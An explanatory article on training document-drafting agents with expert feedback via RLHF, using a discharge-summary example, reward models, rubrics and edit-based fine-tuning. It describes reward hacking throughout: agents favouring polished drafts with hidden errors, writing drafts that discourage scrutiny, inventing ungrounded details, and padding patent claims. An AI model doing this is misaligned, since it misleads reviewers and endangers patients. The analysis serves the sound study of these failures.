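# Training document-drafting agents on expert reviewers' feedback, and how that feedback loop fails

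## What the feedback loop is and what its parts do

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. People rate or compare its outputs, and training makes outputs like the ones they favoured more probable. An organisation can use RLHF to train a drafting agent, a language model that writes documents for a qualified person to review, often using search and other tools. The documents might be discharge summaries, patent claims or research reports. The reviewer has to read each draft before signing it off anyway, so collecting their judgements seems to take little extra work, and each round of training should leave them with less to fix.

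Training, though, increases a number that represents those judgements. Whether the documents get better depends on how closely that number follows their quality, and it can diverge from their quality at several points in the loop.

### A discharge summary and five minutes to check it

A discharge summary documents the test results, diagnoses, treatment and follow-up for a patient's hospital stay. Clinicians usually compile it by hand from the electronic record, about 80% of which is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a study at a London hospital trust. Because this work is slow, it is an obvious job for a drafting agent.

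Suppose a 72-year-old woman who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, spends six days in hospital with pneumonia. On the second day her kidney function worsens and the team stops the lisinopril. According to a note in her chart, her family doctor should repeat the blood test in a week before restarting the drug. Her admission scan also shows a 9 mm nodule in one lung, and the radiologist recommends another scan in three months.

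The agent reads the chart and writes two drafts. Draft A is pleasant to read. It describes the pneumonia and the antibiotics correctly under clear headings and ends with a paragraph of general advice on rest and fluids. But its medication list still includes lisinopril, and it never mentions the nodule. Draft B gets both points right, but its paragraphs are in a confusing order.

A ward physician has about five minutes for each draft. In Draft A, she checks the diagnosis and the antibiotics. The medication list looks familiar because it matches the one from admission, and nothing on the page prompts her to think of a nodule. She rates the draft 5 out of 7. The layout of Draft B irritates her, and she spends some time moving paragraphs around. She rates it 5 as well. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often reorganise and condense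 AI drafts, as well as correcting names, doses and test details.

### Once round the loop

The agent could have written many other drafts from the same chart. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in it. The policy is the agent viewed as a probability distribution over the drafts it could write for a given request, and training changes that distribution.

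The organisation combines the physician's two ratings with several thousand from her colleagues and uses them to train a second model, called a reward model. The reward model takes in a chart and a draft and outputs one number, a prediction of how reviewers would rate the draft. It has no access to the reviewers' reasons. If highly rated drafts tended to have clear headings and a closing paragraph of advice, it will probably give higher scores to drafts with those features. Suppose it gives Draft A a 6 and Draft B a 5, although the physician rated them equally. The reward model fits a pattern across thousands of ratings, so its predictions will not match some individual ones.

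That output serves as the reward, the number that training tries to increase for each draft. The usual way to increase it is a policy gradient. The agent writes some drafts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the agent's internal weights so that drafts with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less so. Write $x$ for the chart, $y$ for a draft, $r(x,y)$ for its reward, $b$ for the average reward on that chart and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that an agent with weights $\theta$ writes $y$. The expected reward $J$ then rises fastest in the direction

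$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Moving the weights along the gradient of the logarithm makes draft $y$ more probable. The bracketed term, which contains the reward, determines how far the weights move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one.

A toy calculation shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose the agent can write only Drafts A and B, each with probability 50%. The average reward is 5.5, and A scores half a point above it and B half a point below. Each draft has one adjustable weight, its probability is proportional to the exponential of that weight, and the step size is 0.8. One update raises Draft A's probability from 50% to about 60%, and ten updates raise it to about 92%. A real agent has billions of weights and many more possible drafts, but the updates push it in the same direction.

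The facts about lisinopril can affect this update only through $r$. If the reward model fails to detect the error, nothing else in the formula will correct for it. The reward also applies to the whole draft, so the update makes the wrong medication line more probable along with the good headings.

The agent then writes drafts for new patients, physicians judge them, and the loop starts again with a somewhat different policy.

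### Origins, and why a model stands in for the reviewer

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this loop to Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one. A reward model learned from their choices while the agent trained against that model. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, the team trained a simulated robot to do backflips, which are hard to specify in a hand-written reward.

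They also tried collecting comparisons only at the start of training, which worked badly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. The reward model had captured part of what people wanted, and the agent had begun behaving in ways that nobody had judged. This is a good reason to keep collecting ratings after the first batch.

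Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to general writing tasks at OpenAI. They started with the language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The team trained a reward model on the rankings, then updated the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy. Evaluators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

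Accuracy also improved by at least one measure. On tasks where the output should contain only information from the input, as in a discharge summary, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some of that gain must come from the example answers rather than the feedback loop, but the result shows that training on human judgements can go along with more accurate text.

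Neither team had people score every output during training, because it would have taken too long. Ouyang and colleagues trained their policy on 256,000 scored outputs, in batches of 512. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that clinicians in simulations needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit an AI draft. At that pace, physicians would spend about 38 hours reading each batch before it could change the agent. All 500 batches would take 19,200 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work for one person. With a reward model, the organisation can pay for a limited set of judgements and reuse them. Christiano and colleagues estimated that this cut the human input by a factor of roughly 1,000. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used 64,832 human comparisons for training runs of a million scored summaries each.

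The shortage is worse when the reviewers are experts, because each review takes longer. Contractors made each Atari comparison in three to five seconds, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. At 4.5 minutes each, 5,000 physician reviews would take 375 hours. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) proposes using a panel of language models to check discharge summaries, on the grounds that expert review is too slow and expensive for routine use.

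Some recent work gets much more training out of each expert judgement. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard had experts grade only about 100 examples and explain their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. A language model then applied the rubric throughout training to about 632,000 outputs, eight for each of 79,000 questions. Their agent rewrote search queries for a public question-answering dataset, which is a much smaller task than drafting a document, so 100 examples may well be too few for discharge summaries.

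By 2026, expert criteria had spread to several professions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys rubrics in healthcare, law, education, finance and academic research. It includes HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which 262 physicians helped produce 48,562 criteria. Researchers were also turning rubrics into training rewards, and in *ConRub-Med* (2026), a method for medical question answering, language models generate and cross-check the criteria themselves.

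### Accuracy, approval and the reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes among what developers want, what hurried people rate highly, and what training optimises. Drafts A and B score differently on each of the three.

A draft is accurate if its statements are true and supported by its sources, and it omits nothing important, regardless of what reviewers think of it. A second physician with enough time and the whole chart would find two material errors in Draft A and none in Draft B. Approval is how favourably reviewers judge a draft under their usual working conditions, and both drafts score 5 out of 7. The reward that training optimises is the reward model's output, which is 6 for Draft A and 5 for Draft B. Training therefore pushes the agent towards Draft A, even though Draft B is more accurate.

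A reviewer's approval is considerable evidence of accuracy. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports both kinds of slip in a small audit of 50 AI drafts, which contained six omissions and one invented passage about a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft with the invented passage deleted it, and the least experienced one left it in. One case is too few to estimate how often this happens. Physicians writing the same notes by hand left out the items missing from the AI drafts in 21 of 36 cases, which the researchers took as a sign that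 the items were not very important. It also suggests that a reviewer would probably not notice them missing from a draft.

A draft that gets few edits may still contain errors, because reviewers don't correct errors they miss. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revising accounts of 100 hospital stays changed 31.5% of the AI-written text and 44.8% of the physician-written text, and the researchers concluded that the AI versions were of higher quality. That may be right, but it assumes the physicians noticed what was wrong.

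Approval also depends on what the organisation asks for. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when judging training data, then reversed that priority for the final evaluation. The same people could therefore rank the same two drafts differently under the two sets of instructions.

Converting approval into reward loses more information. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of the contractors whose judgments they were trained on, and 69.6% of other contractors' preferences. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so much of the error probably reflects real disagreement between people, which no reward model could remove. Training still treats each prediction as a fact about the draft.

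Reducing a judgement to one number can hide a difference that reviewers saw. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital scored 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written each one. The AI versions were less complete but more concise, and the total scores did not differ. Yet both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI version in 85.3%. Using the total score as the reward would therefore not, on average, train an agent to write more like the physicians.

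Rubrics do not automatically fix this. *MetaRubric* (2026) documents language-model judges that award credit for a criterion even when the answer lacks the required information. Such a judge could give Draft A points for "lists follow-up of unexpected scan findings" even if the draft never mentions the nodule.

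## Choosing what reviewers record: scores, comparisons, checklists or edits

The physician who gave both drafts 5 out of 7 could have used that time to choose the better draft, work through a checklist, correct the text, or just sign it or send it back. The hospital could also have skipped her opinion and waited to see how the patient did. Whichever method the hospital chooses, the reward can only reflect what is recorded.

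The table shows Draft A, which wrongly lists lisinopril and omits the lung nodule, judged in each of these ways. The times are illustrative.

| Form | What the physician or hospital records | Reviewer's time | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 out of 7 | 5 minutes | Which parts she checked, and why she took off two points |
| Choice between drafts | Prefers A to B, because B is in a confusing order | 10 minutes for both | Whether either draft is fit to sign |
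| Checklist | "Medication list matches discharge orders": no. "Lists follow-up of unexpected scan findings": no | 10 minutes, plus the work of writing the list | Anything nobody thought to put on the list |
| Edit | Deletes the advice on rest and fluids, leaves lisinopril in | 5 minutes, which she would spend anyway | Errors she missed, and her reasons for each change |
| Accept or reject | Accepts | A few seconds after reading | Everything except the verdict |
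| Institutional outcome | No readmission within 30 days | None | Whether the summary had anything to do with it |

Only the checklist reveals the errors, because two of its questions require the physician to check the discharge orders and the scan report. Without those two questions, Draft A could have received full marks.

### Scores and accept-or-reject decisions

A score lets an organisation compare drafts about different patients, and it takes seconds to record once the reviewer has read the draft. But a single total can hide differences that reviewers noticed, as it did in the Dutch comparison of discharge summaries.

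Scoring each quality separately can reveal differences that a single score would hide. In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), three physicians graded outpatient notes from 1 to 5, with separate scores for accuracy, completeness and readiness for real-world use. Some of the notes came from other physicians and some from LLaMA-Clinic, a model the team had trained to write notes from doctor–patient conversations. On the section that sets out diagnoses and treatment plans, LLaMA-Clinic's notes scored a tenth of a point higher than the physicians' notes for readiness but slightly lower for accuracy.

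A gap that small doesn't mean much with three graders and no significance test, but the grading instructions show how it could arise. Graders were to imagine proofreading each note before filing it, and the instructions suggested that the best note might be the one needing the fewest edits "even if it contains some minor error". A physician who followed them could knowingly give a high readiness score to a note with a mistake.

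Accept-or-reject decisions take almost no extra effort to collect, because the reviewer has to make one anyway. But they carry very little information when nearly all of them are the same. If reviewers accept 95% of drafts, each decision carries about 0.29 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for an evenly balanced choice between two drafts. A physician who rejects a draft also usually has to write the summary herself, so her acceptance may mean only that fixing the draft looked quicker than starting again.

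### Choosing between drafts

With a comparison, the reviewer only has to decide which draft is better, so a strict reviewer and a lenient one can give the same answer. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-Clinic on such comparisons. Using 147 staged conversations between doctors and patients, the model wrote three versions of each section of the clinical note. Internal medicine physicians then picked the best and the worst, which ranked all three.

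The best of three notes may still be wrong, especially if all three contain the same error, so the physicians also made small corrections, including factual ones, to the note they preferred. This is sensible and takes little extra work, because the physician has just read the note.

Their instructions listed clinical readiness, correctness and adherence to the required format as grounds for preferring a note. The physicians were also told to ignore errors of medical knowledge if the information came up in the conversation. If the doctor recommended a wrong dose and the note repeated it, the note counted as correct. That is reasonable for a model meant to record what people said. But the comparisons then measure only a note's faithfulness to its source, so an organisation could not use them to teach its agent to flag a dangerous dose.

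The team trained the model on these choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred notes more probable relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. Two of the three physicians thought the notes contained noticeably fewer invented statements after one round. The team stopped after two rounds, partly because the physicians' labelling was the most time-consuming step in the project.

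Careful comparisons take longer still. In *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), nurse practitioners compared pairs of hospital summaries only on how well the patient's earlier notes supported them, with instructions to ignore usefulness and organisation. The 90 judgements took 30 hours, or 20 minutes each, and all three reviewers agreed on 19 of the 30 pairs. A ward physician with five minutes per draft cannot check this carefully. If the hospital asks her which draft she prefers, her answer will depend heavily on how the drafts read.

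### Checklists

A checklist helps most with omissions, such as the missing nodule. The completed checklist also shows which requirements a draft failed, so the organisation can tell whether its agent is getting better at, say, medication lists.

Agreeing on what belongs on the list is difficult. Wang and colleagues found that the reference notes in their dataset varied widely in format and quality, so their physicians first had to agree on a standard layout. The layout reflected the views of internal medicine physicians at one organisation, and the team warned that it might not suit other specialties, such as orthopaedic surgery.

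Layout is also easy to check. Anyone can see whether a note lists each medical problem separately, but a clinician has to think about whether it covers everything important. A checklist of mostly easy items will favour tidy drafts like Draft A. Weighting the items produces a rubric, and the next section explains how to turn a rubric into a reward.

### Patent grants as feedback

Sometimes an institution already judges the documents. Patent examiners, for example, decide whether to grant an application's claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent would cover. A training team can use these decisions for free. Lee (2024), in *InstructPatentGPT*, used them to train a model to write patent claims. The training followed the same three stages as InstructGPT, ending with PPO.

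Ideally, Lee would have compared claims that examiners granted with claims they rejected. The available dataset of rejections didn't include the text of the claims, so he used claims from applications as published before any grant. He gave granted claims a reward of 1 and pre-grant claims a reward of 0. Because the data linked granted patents to their own earlier applications, many of the claims rewarded 0 were probably first versions of claims that examiners later approved.

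Lee trained eight reward models, one for each branch of AI technology, to tell granted claims from pre-grant ones. They were right 70% to 77% of the time, while guessing would be right slightly over half the time. Length may explain much of their accuracy. In the machine-learning data, granted claims were 57% longer on average than pre-grant ones. Applicants often add limitations to get a claim past the examiner, which makes the claim longer and narrows what the patent covers. Clients usually want broad protection, so training an agent purely to get claims granted could produce patents that are easy to obtain but not worth much.

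Lee also tried rewarding one of these features directly, by counting limiting words such as "wherein". In one run the model produced a claim containing 173 of them. The text got worse as the claims grew longer, and eventually the reward collapsed to zero.

Institutional outcomes for discharge summaries would be harder to interpret. Whether a patient returns to hospital depends mostly on her illness, her treatment and her circumstances at home, and only slightly on the summary. The result also arrives weeks after the agent wrote the draft.

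### What clinicians change when they edit

Of these forms, edits seem to provide the most useful feedback for the reviewer's effort, because she makes them as part of her normal work and they show exactly where the draft fell short and what she wanted instead. But an edit can also contain information that the agent had no way of knowing.

Jeong and colleagues examined this in 30,000 patient encounters from a commercial AI scribe, a product that drafts notes from recorded visits. The encounters took place between 2023 and 2026 and covered more than 50 specialties. In the Assessment and Plan section, where the clinician gives a diagnosis and next steps, the team estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit, a change based on information the agent was never given. For example, the clinician might have noticed something during the examination without saying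 it aloud, or talked to a colleague afterwards.

The estimate is rough. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers, checking 20 encounters by hand, found it was right in 80% of them. Multiplying the two gives 45.6%. With so small a check, sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 32% and 54%, and the calculation leaves out ungrounded edits that the model missed. Even 32% would be a serious problem for anyone planning to train on these notes.

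To sort the useful edits from the rest, the team divided each revision into atomic edits, the smallest changes that each have a single reason behind them. They classified these in three ways:

- **Clinical or non-clinical.** A clinical edit changes the medical content. It may correct an error, add something missing, remove inessential detail, make a statement more specific, or change how certain it sounds. A non-clinical edit changes only format, organisation or style.
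- **Grounded or ungrounded.** This applies to clinical edits. An edit is grounded if the material given to the agent explains the change.
- **Global or personal.** Most clinicians would make a global edit. A personal edit reflects one clinician's or one group's habits.

Suppose a second physician has half an hour to correct Draft A. She deletes lisinopril and adds the nodule and its follow-up scan. Both edits are clinical, grounded and global, since the chart supports them and nearly any doctor would make them. She turns two paragraphs into bullet points, which is non-clinical and probably personal. She also adds that the patient's daughter will stay with her for the first week. This edit is clinical but ungrounded, because the daughter said so at the bedside and nobody wrote it down. It is true and useful to the family doctor, but it is a bad training example because the agent could not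 have found it in the chart.

### Training on raw and filtered edits

Jeong and colleagues trained their models by supervised fine-tuning, not PPO. There was no reward and no scoring of new drafts. The model simply learned to reproduce the edited text. If $x$ is the chart and $y'$ the edited summary, with tokens $y'_1, y'_2, \dots$, training reduces

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y'_t \mid x, y'_1, \dots, y'_{t-1}).$$

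The loss $L$ falls as the model gives higher probability to each successive piece of the edited summary. When the summary mentions the daughter's visit but the chart doesn't, the model can only lower its loss by becoming more likely to write such sentences without evidence. After enough examples, it may start writing such sentences for patients who live alone.

Real edits to clinical notes are not publicly available, so the team built a semi-synthetic dataset from 5,821 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III, a public collection of patient records. Three small open-weight language models drafted the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts the patient's stay. A larger model, GPT-5.5, then edited each draft to match the clinician's original summary, first in content and then in style. Nurse practitioners examined 25 of the simulated edits and judged them all reasonable.

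GPT-5.5 also classified the edits and reversed the ungrounded ones to make a filtered training set. The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the three models. The first measure, MEDCON, is higher when a summary's clinical terms match those in the clinician's version.

| Training data | Match with clinician's summary (0–1) | Statements the chart supports | Accuracy rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
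| None (original model) | 0.253 | 90% | 3.39 |
| Raw edits | 0.380 | 75% | 1.94 |
| Half the ungrounded edits removed | 0.372 | 81% | 2.40 |
| All flagged ungrounded edits removed | 0.371 | 88% | 3.32 |

Training on raw edits made the summaries much more similar to a clinician's but much less accurate. Filtering the edits kept nearly all of the similarity and recovered most of the lost accuracy. All three models lost accuracy on raw edits, though the smallest, Gemma-3-4B, fell only from 2.32 to 2.14. With filtering, it reached 3.16, above its original score.

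Nurse practitioners confirmed the pattern on ten admissions. In eight, they found the original models' summaries better supported than those from models trained on raw edits. After training on filtered edits, the summaries were at least as well supported as the original models' summaries in nine. Removing the personal edits as well gave a less clear result, with five summaries better, one equal and four worse. That may be because the classification was unreliable. GPT-5.5 agreed with experts on whether an edit was global or personal in only 13 of 25 cases, compared with 75% to 80% on whether it was grounded.

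The results depend partly on which model does the filtering. When Claude Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 as the filter, Qwen's accuracy rating recovered to about 2.85, well above the result for raw edits but below the 3.32 in the table. MIMIC-III may also lack notes that the original clinicians could see, so some edits that looked ungrounded may have been based on those notes.

For a drafting agent under expert review, the experiment's largest limitation is probably that the simulated reviewer was more thorough than a real one would be. GPT-5.5 had the clinician's finished summary and instructions to add every clinical detail missing from the draft. Its edits lengthened Qwen's drafts from 107 words to 305 on average. A physician with five minutes would rarely add so much, and she would miss things. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that ungrounded edits can teach a model to invent content,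 but little evidence about the errors that real reviewers leave in.

PPO could cause the same problem. A reward model trained to prefer edited drafts over the originals might learn to score added personal detail highly, and the agent could then earn reward by making some up. Jeong and colleagues did not test this. In either case, an organisation needs to save exactly what the agent could see when it wrote each draft, so that people can later tell which edits were grounded in that material.

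### Edit distance and untouched drafts

It is tempting to skip the classification and just measure how much the reviewer changed. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. If $d(y, y')$ is the distance in words between draft $y$ and final version $y'$, a simple reward would be

$$r = 1 - \frac{d(y, y')}{\max(|y|, |y'|)},$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the draft in words. An untouched draft gets the full reward of 1.

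Suppose both drafts are 300 words long. In Draft B, the physician moves an 80-word paragraph from the top to the end. That takes about 80 deletions and 80 insertions, and the reward drops to 0.47. If she spotted the error in Draft A, she would delete the four words "lisinopril 10 mg daily", and the reward would drop only to 0.99. But she misses it, so the error doesn't lower the reward at all. An agent trained on this reward would learn a lot about paragraph order and almost nothing about medication.

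Weighting clinical edits more heavily would fix part of this, but it would not help with errors the reviewer overlooks or with ungrounded edits, which penalize the agent for lacking information nobody gave it. The Qwen results also show that summaries can move closer to what clinicians write while the chart supports less of their content. Jeong and colleagues describe edit distance as a coarse proxy that other researchers have used to monitor editing, and monitoring seems a safer use for it.

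"Left unedited" also lumps together several different events. The physician may have checked the draft carefully and found it correct, read it and missed an error, skimmed it at the end of a shift, or decided that a clumsy sentence wasn't worth fixing. Physicians sometimes send erroneous drafts unedited, as a later section describes. If the agent receives full reward in all these cases, it can do well by writing drafts that discourage scrutiny. Logging how long the draft was open and whether the reviewer looked at the source documents would separate some of these cases.

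### Drafts that nobody used

Clinicians ignore some drafts and write their own, so those drafts yield no edits. In one study, 75 health professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the AI drafts. Feedback on the drafts people use comes from a selected sample, and it can differ a lot from what reviewers would have found in the rest.

Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 discharge summaries, 600 for simple hospital stays and 400 for complicated ones. It makes a material error in 5% of the simple cases and 30% of the complicated ones, so 150 drafts, or 15%, contain an error. Physicians trust it more with simple cases, so they use 30% of those drafts (180) and 5% of the complicated ones (20). About 15 of these 200 used drafts, or 7.5%, contain an error.

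Even if the physicians caught all those errors, the error rate the organisation measured would be half the true rate. Nine-tenths of the edits would come from simple stays, so a reward model trained on them would be trained on few of the cases where the agent does worst. Physicians would also differ in how often they used the drafts, so the preferences of a few frequent users could dominate the data.

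Studies of edits can have similar gaps. The 45% estimate from Jeong and colleagues applies to notes that clinicians edited, so it doesn't cover notes they signed unchanged or discarded. Their experiment also excluded admissions whose charts were too long for the model to read, and those were probably among the more complicated ones.

An unused draft isn't necessarily a rejected one, because the clinician may never have opened it. It is better to record non-use separately and send reviewers a random sample of all drafts, used or unused. The organisation has to pay for these reviews because they fall outside the clinician's normal work.

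## Turning the judgements into a reward function

The hospital can turn its reviewers' judgements into a reward in three main ways: train a model to predict scores, fit a model to comparisons, or have a language model work through a checklist and add up the points. With any of these, enough good prose can make up for an error, so it is useful to know how much that takes.

### Predicting scores by regression

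The same rating can mean different things from different physicians. Suppose the ward physician's ratings average 5.5 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1, while a stricter colleague's average 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If each gives a different draft a 5, the ward physician's rating is slightly below her average, while her colleague's is about as high as he ever goes. A reward model trained on the raw numbers would treat the two drafts as equally good.

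The usual fix is to standardise each reviewer's scale. If reviewer $j$ gives a score $s$, and that reviewer's scores have mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the standardised score is

$$z = \frac{s - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

Her 5 becomes −0.5 and his becomes +2. This corrects for both how harshly each person scores and how widely they spread their scores, as *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) explains. *LENS* (2022) used the same method on 0–100 ratings to train an automatic measure of text simplification.

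To build the reward model, engineers take a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. Call that number $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. Regression adjusts the weights to minimise the average squared error over $N$ rated drafts:

$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_i) - z_i\big)^2.$$

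The prediction that minimises squared error is the average of the reviewers' ratings. If half the physicians love terse summaries (+1) and half dislike them (−1), a terse summary gets a predicted score of 0, the same as one that everybody finds ordinary.

Standardising each reviewer's scores goes wrong when reviewers see different kinds of drafts. A physician on a ward full of complicated cases will probably receive worse drafts and give lower scores, and subtracting her average erases that real difference in quality. The hospital can avoid this by assigning drafts at random, or at least by having everyone rate some of the same ones.

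It also takes a fair number of ratings to estimate one person's average. Statisticians handle this with shrinkage, which pulls each reviewer's estimate towards the group's. The weight on the reviewer's own estimate is

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true averages across reviewers and $V$ is the sampling variance of this reviewer's estimate. Suppose $\tau^2$ is 0.25 and one person's ratings have a variance of 1. After four ratings, $V$ is 0.25 and the reviewer's own average gets half the weight. After 36, it gets 90%.

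*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) tested shrinkage on 0–100 ratings from 1,394 people. With one shared formula for converting a reward model's output into a person's score, the typical error was 25.5 points. A separate formula for each person cut it to 23.7, and shrinkage cut it to 23.3, so most of the improvement came from giving each person a separate formula. The model got no better at picking which of two answers a person preferred, because rescaling its output doesn't change how it ranks the answers.

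Coarse scales also cause problems, because ratings from 1 to 5 take only five values and tend to cluster. *ReasonEdit* (2026), which deals with judging edited images, therefore replaced standardised scores with each rating's percentile among that annotator's ratings.

### Fitting comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model

Some reviewers' scales may be distorted in ways that adjusting for their mean and standard deviation can't correct. A common response, which *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) describes, is to discard the scores and keep only each reviewer's ranking. The Bradley–Terry model can turn these rankings back into scores.

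It gives each draft a positive strength $p$. The probability that a reviewer prefers Draft A to Draft B is A's share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}.$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) then writes each strength as $e^{r}$, so that the reward $r$ can be any positive or negative number. Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

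$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If A's reward is 1.0 higher than B's, then $e^{-1}$ is about 0.368 and the probability is 1/1.368, or 73%. A gap of zero means 50%, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

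$$L(\phi) = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_i^{+}) - r_\phi(x_i,y_i^{-})\big).$$

Here $y^{+}$ is the draft the reviewer preferred and $y^{-}$ is the other one. When A scores 1.0 higher than B and the physician chose A, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If she chose B, it adds 1.31.

Training on each choice also changes the gap, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. At a gap of 1.0, the model gives A a probability of 0.73 and B a probability of 0.27, so a vote for B narrows the gap about 2.7 times as much as a vote for A widens it. If 73 of 100 physicians choose A, the changes cancel out and the gap stays at about 1.0.

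The gap therefore depends on how consistently people preferred one draft, which may not reflect how much better it was. The 27 physicians who chose B might include everyone who spotted the lisinopril, but their votes would count no more than votes from people who disliked a heading.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that this loss depends only on the gap between the two drafts' rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every draft for one patient would leave all the predicted choices unchanged, so the reward alone cannot show whether a draft is fit to sign. The 73% figure applies only to rewards fitted in this way. The hospital's reward model instead predicted ratings on a seven-point scale, 6 for Draft A and 5 for Draft B, and a one-point gap on that scale has no fixed meaning as a probability.

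### Scores, comparisons, or both

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods using chatbot answers that annotators had both scored and judged in pairs. The resulting reward models were tested on RewardBench, a general benchmark that measures how often a model picks the better of two answers. Regression on helpfulness scores reached 93.0%, and the standard Bradley–Terry loss reached 91.5%. Giving more weight to pairs where annotators had a strong preference raised the Bradley–Terry result to 92.7%.

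Training on the scores first and then on the comparisons gave a better result, 93.7%. The comparisons evidently added information. In 45.5% of pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them, just as the ward physician might prefer one of two drafts she had rated 5.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used the same data with many starting models and found that regression performed much better. However, the comparison data left out pairs that annotators couldn't tell apart, which may have given regression an advantage. If the hospital can afford to collect both kinds of judgement, it should probably use both.

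### Adding up a rubric

With a rubric, the hospital decides in advance what deserves credit. A language-model judge reads the chart and the draft and marks each criterion $k$ as met ($c_k = 1$) or unmet ($c_k = 0$). If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a patient with a longer rubric doesn't produce larger rewards.

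Here is a short rubric for the two discharge summaries. Suppose Draft B, besides its confusing order, has no headings and no closing advice.

| Criterion | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and treatment are correct | Met | Met |
| Medication list matches discharge orders | Unmet | Met |
| Lists follow-up of unexpected scan findings | Unmet | Met |
| Has clear headings | Met | Unmet |
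| Paragraphs are in a logical order | Met | Unmet |
| Ends with advice for the patient | Met | Unmet |

The rewards now depend on the weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, labelled criteria "essential", "important" or "optional", with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. If the first three criteria are essential, the rewards depend on the label for the last three, which concern layout and general advice.

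| Weight of each of the last three criteria | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (essential) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (important) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 (optional) | 0.49 | 0.77 |

If that weight is $w$, Draft A scores $1 + 3w$ points and Draft B scores 3, so A scores higher whenever $w$ is above two-thirds. Calling the layout "important" instead of "optional" is enough to make training favour the summary that leaves the patient on lisinopril.

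Low weights aren't a permanent fix either, because every item added to a rubric changes how much the others count. If someone adds four more optional criteria about presentation, and only Draft A meets them, A will have 3.1 points to B's 3.

### What a single number hides

Suppose the agent writes a third draft with A's layout and only one of A's errors, the missing nodule. With the presentation criteria marked optional, it scores 0.74, almost the same as Draft B's 0.77. Draft B is accurate but hard to read, while the third draft could leave a possible cancer without follow-up. Because their scores are so close, the two drafts have almost the same effect on the policy update.

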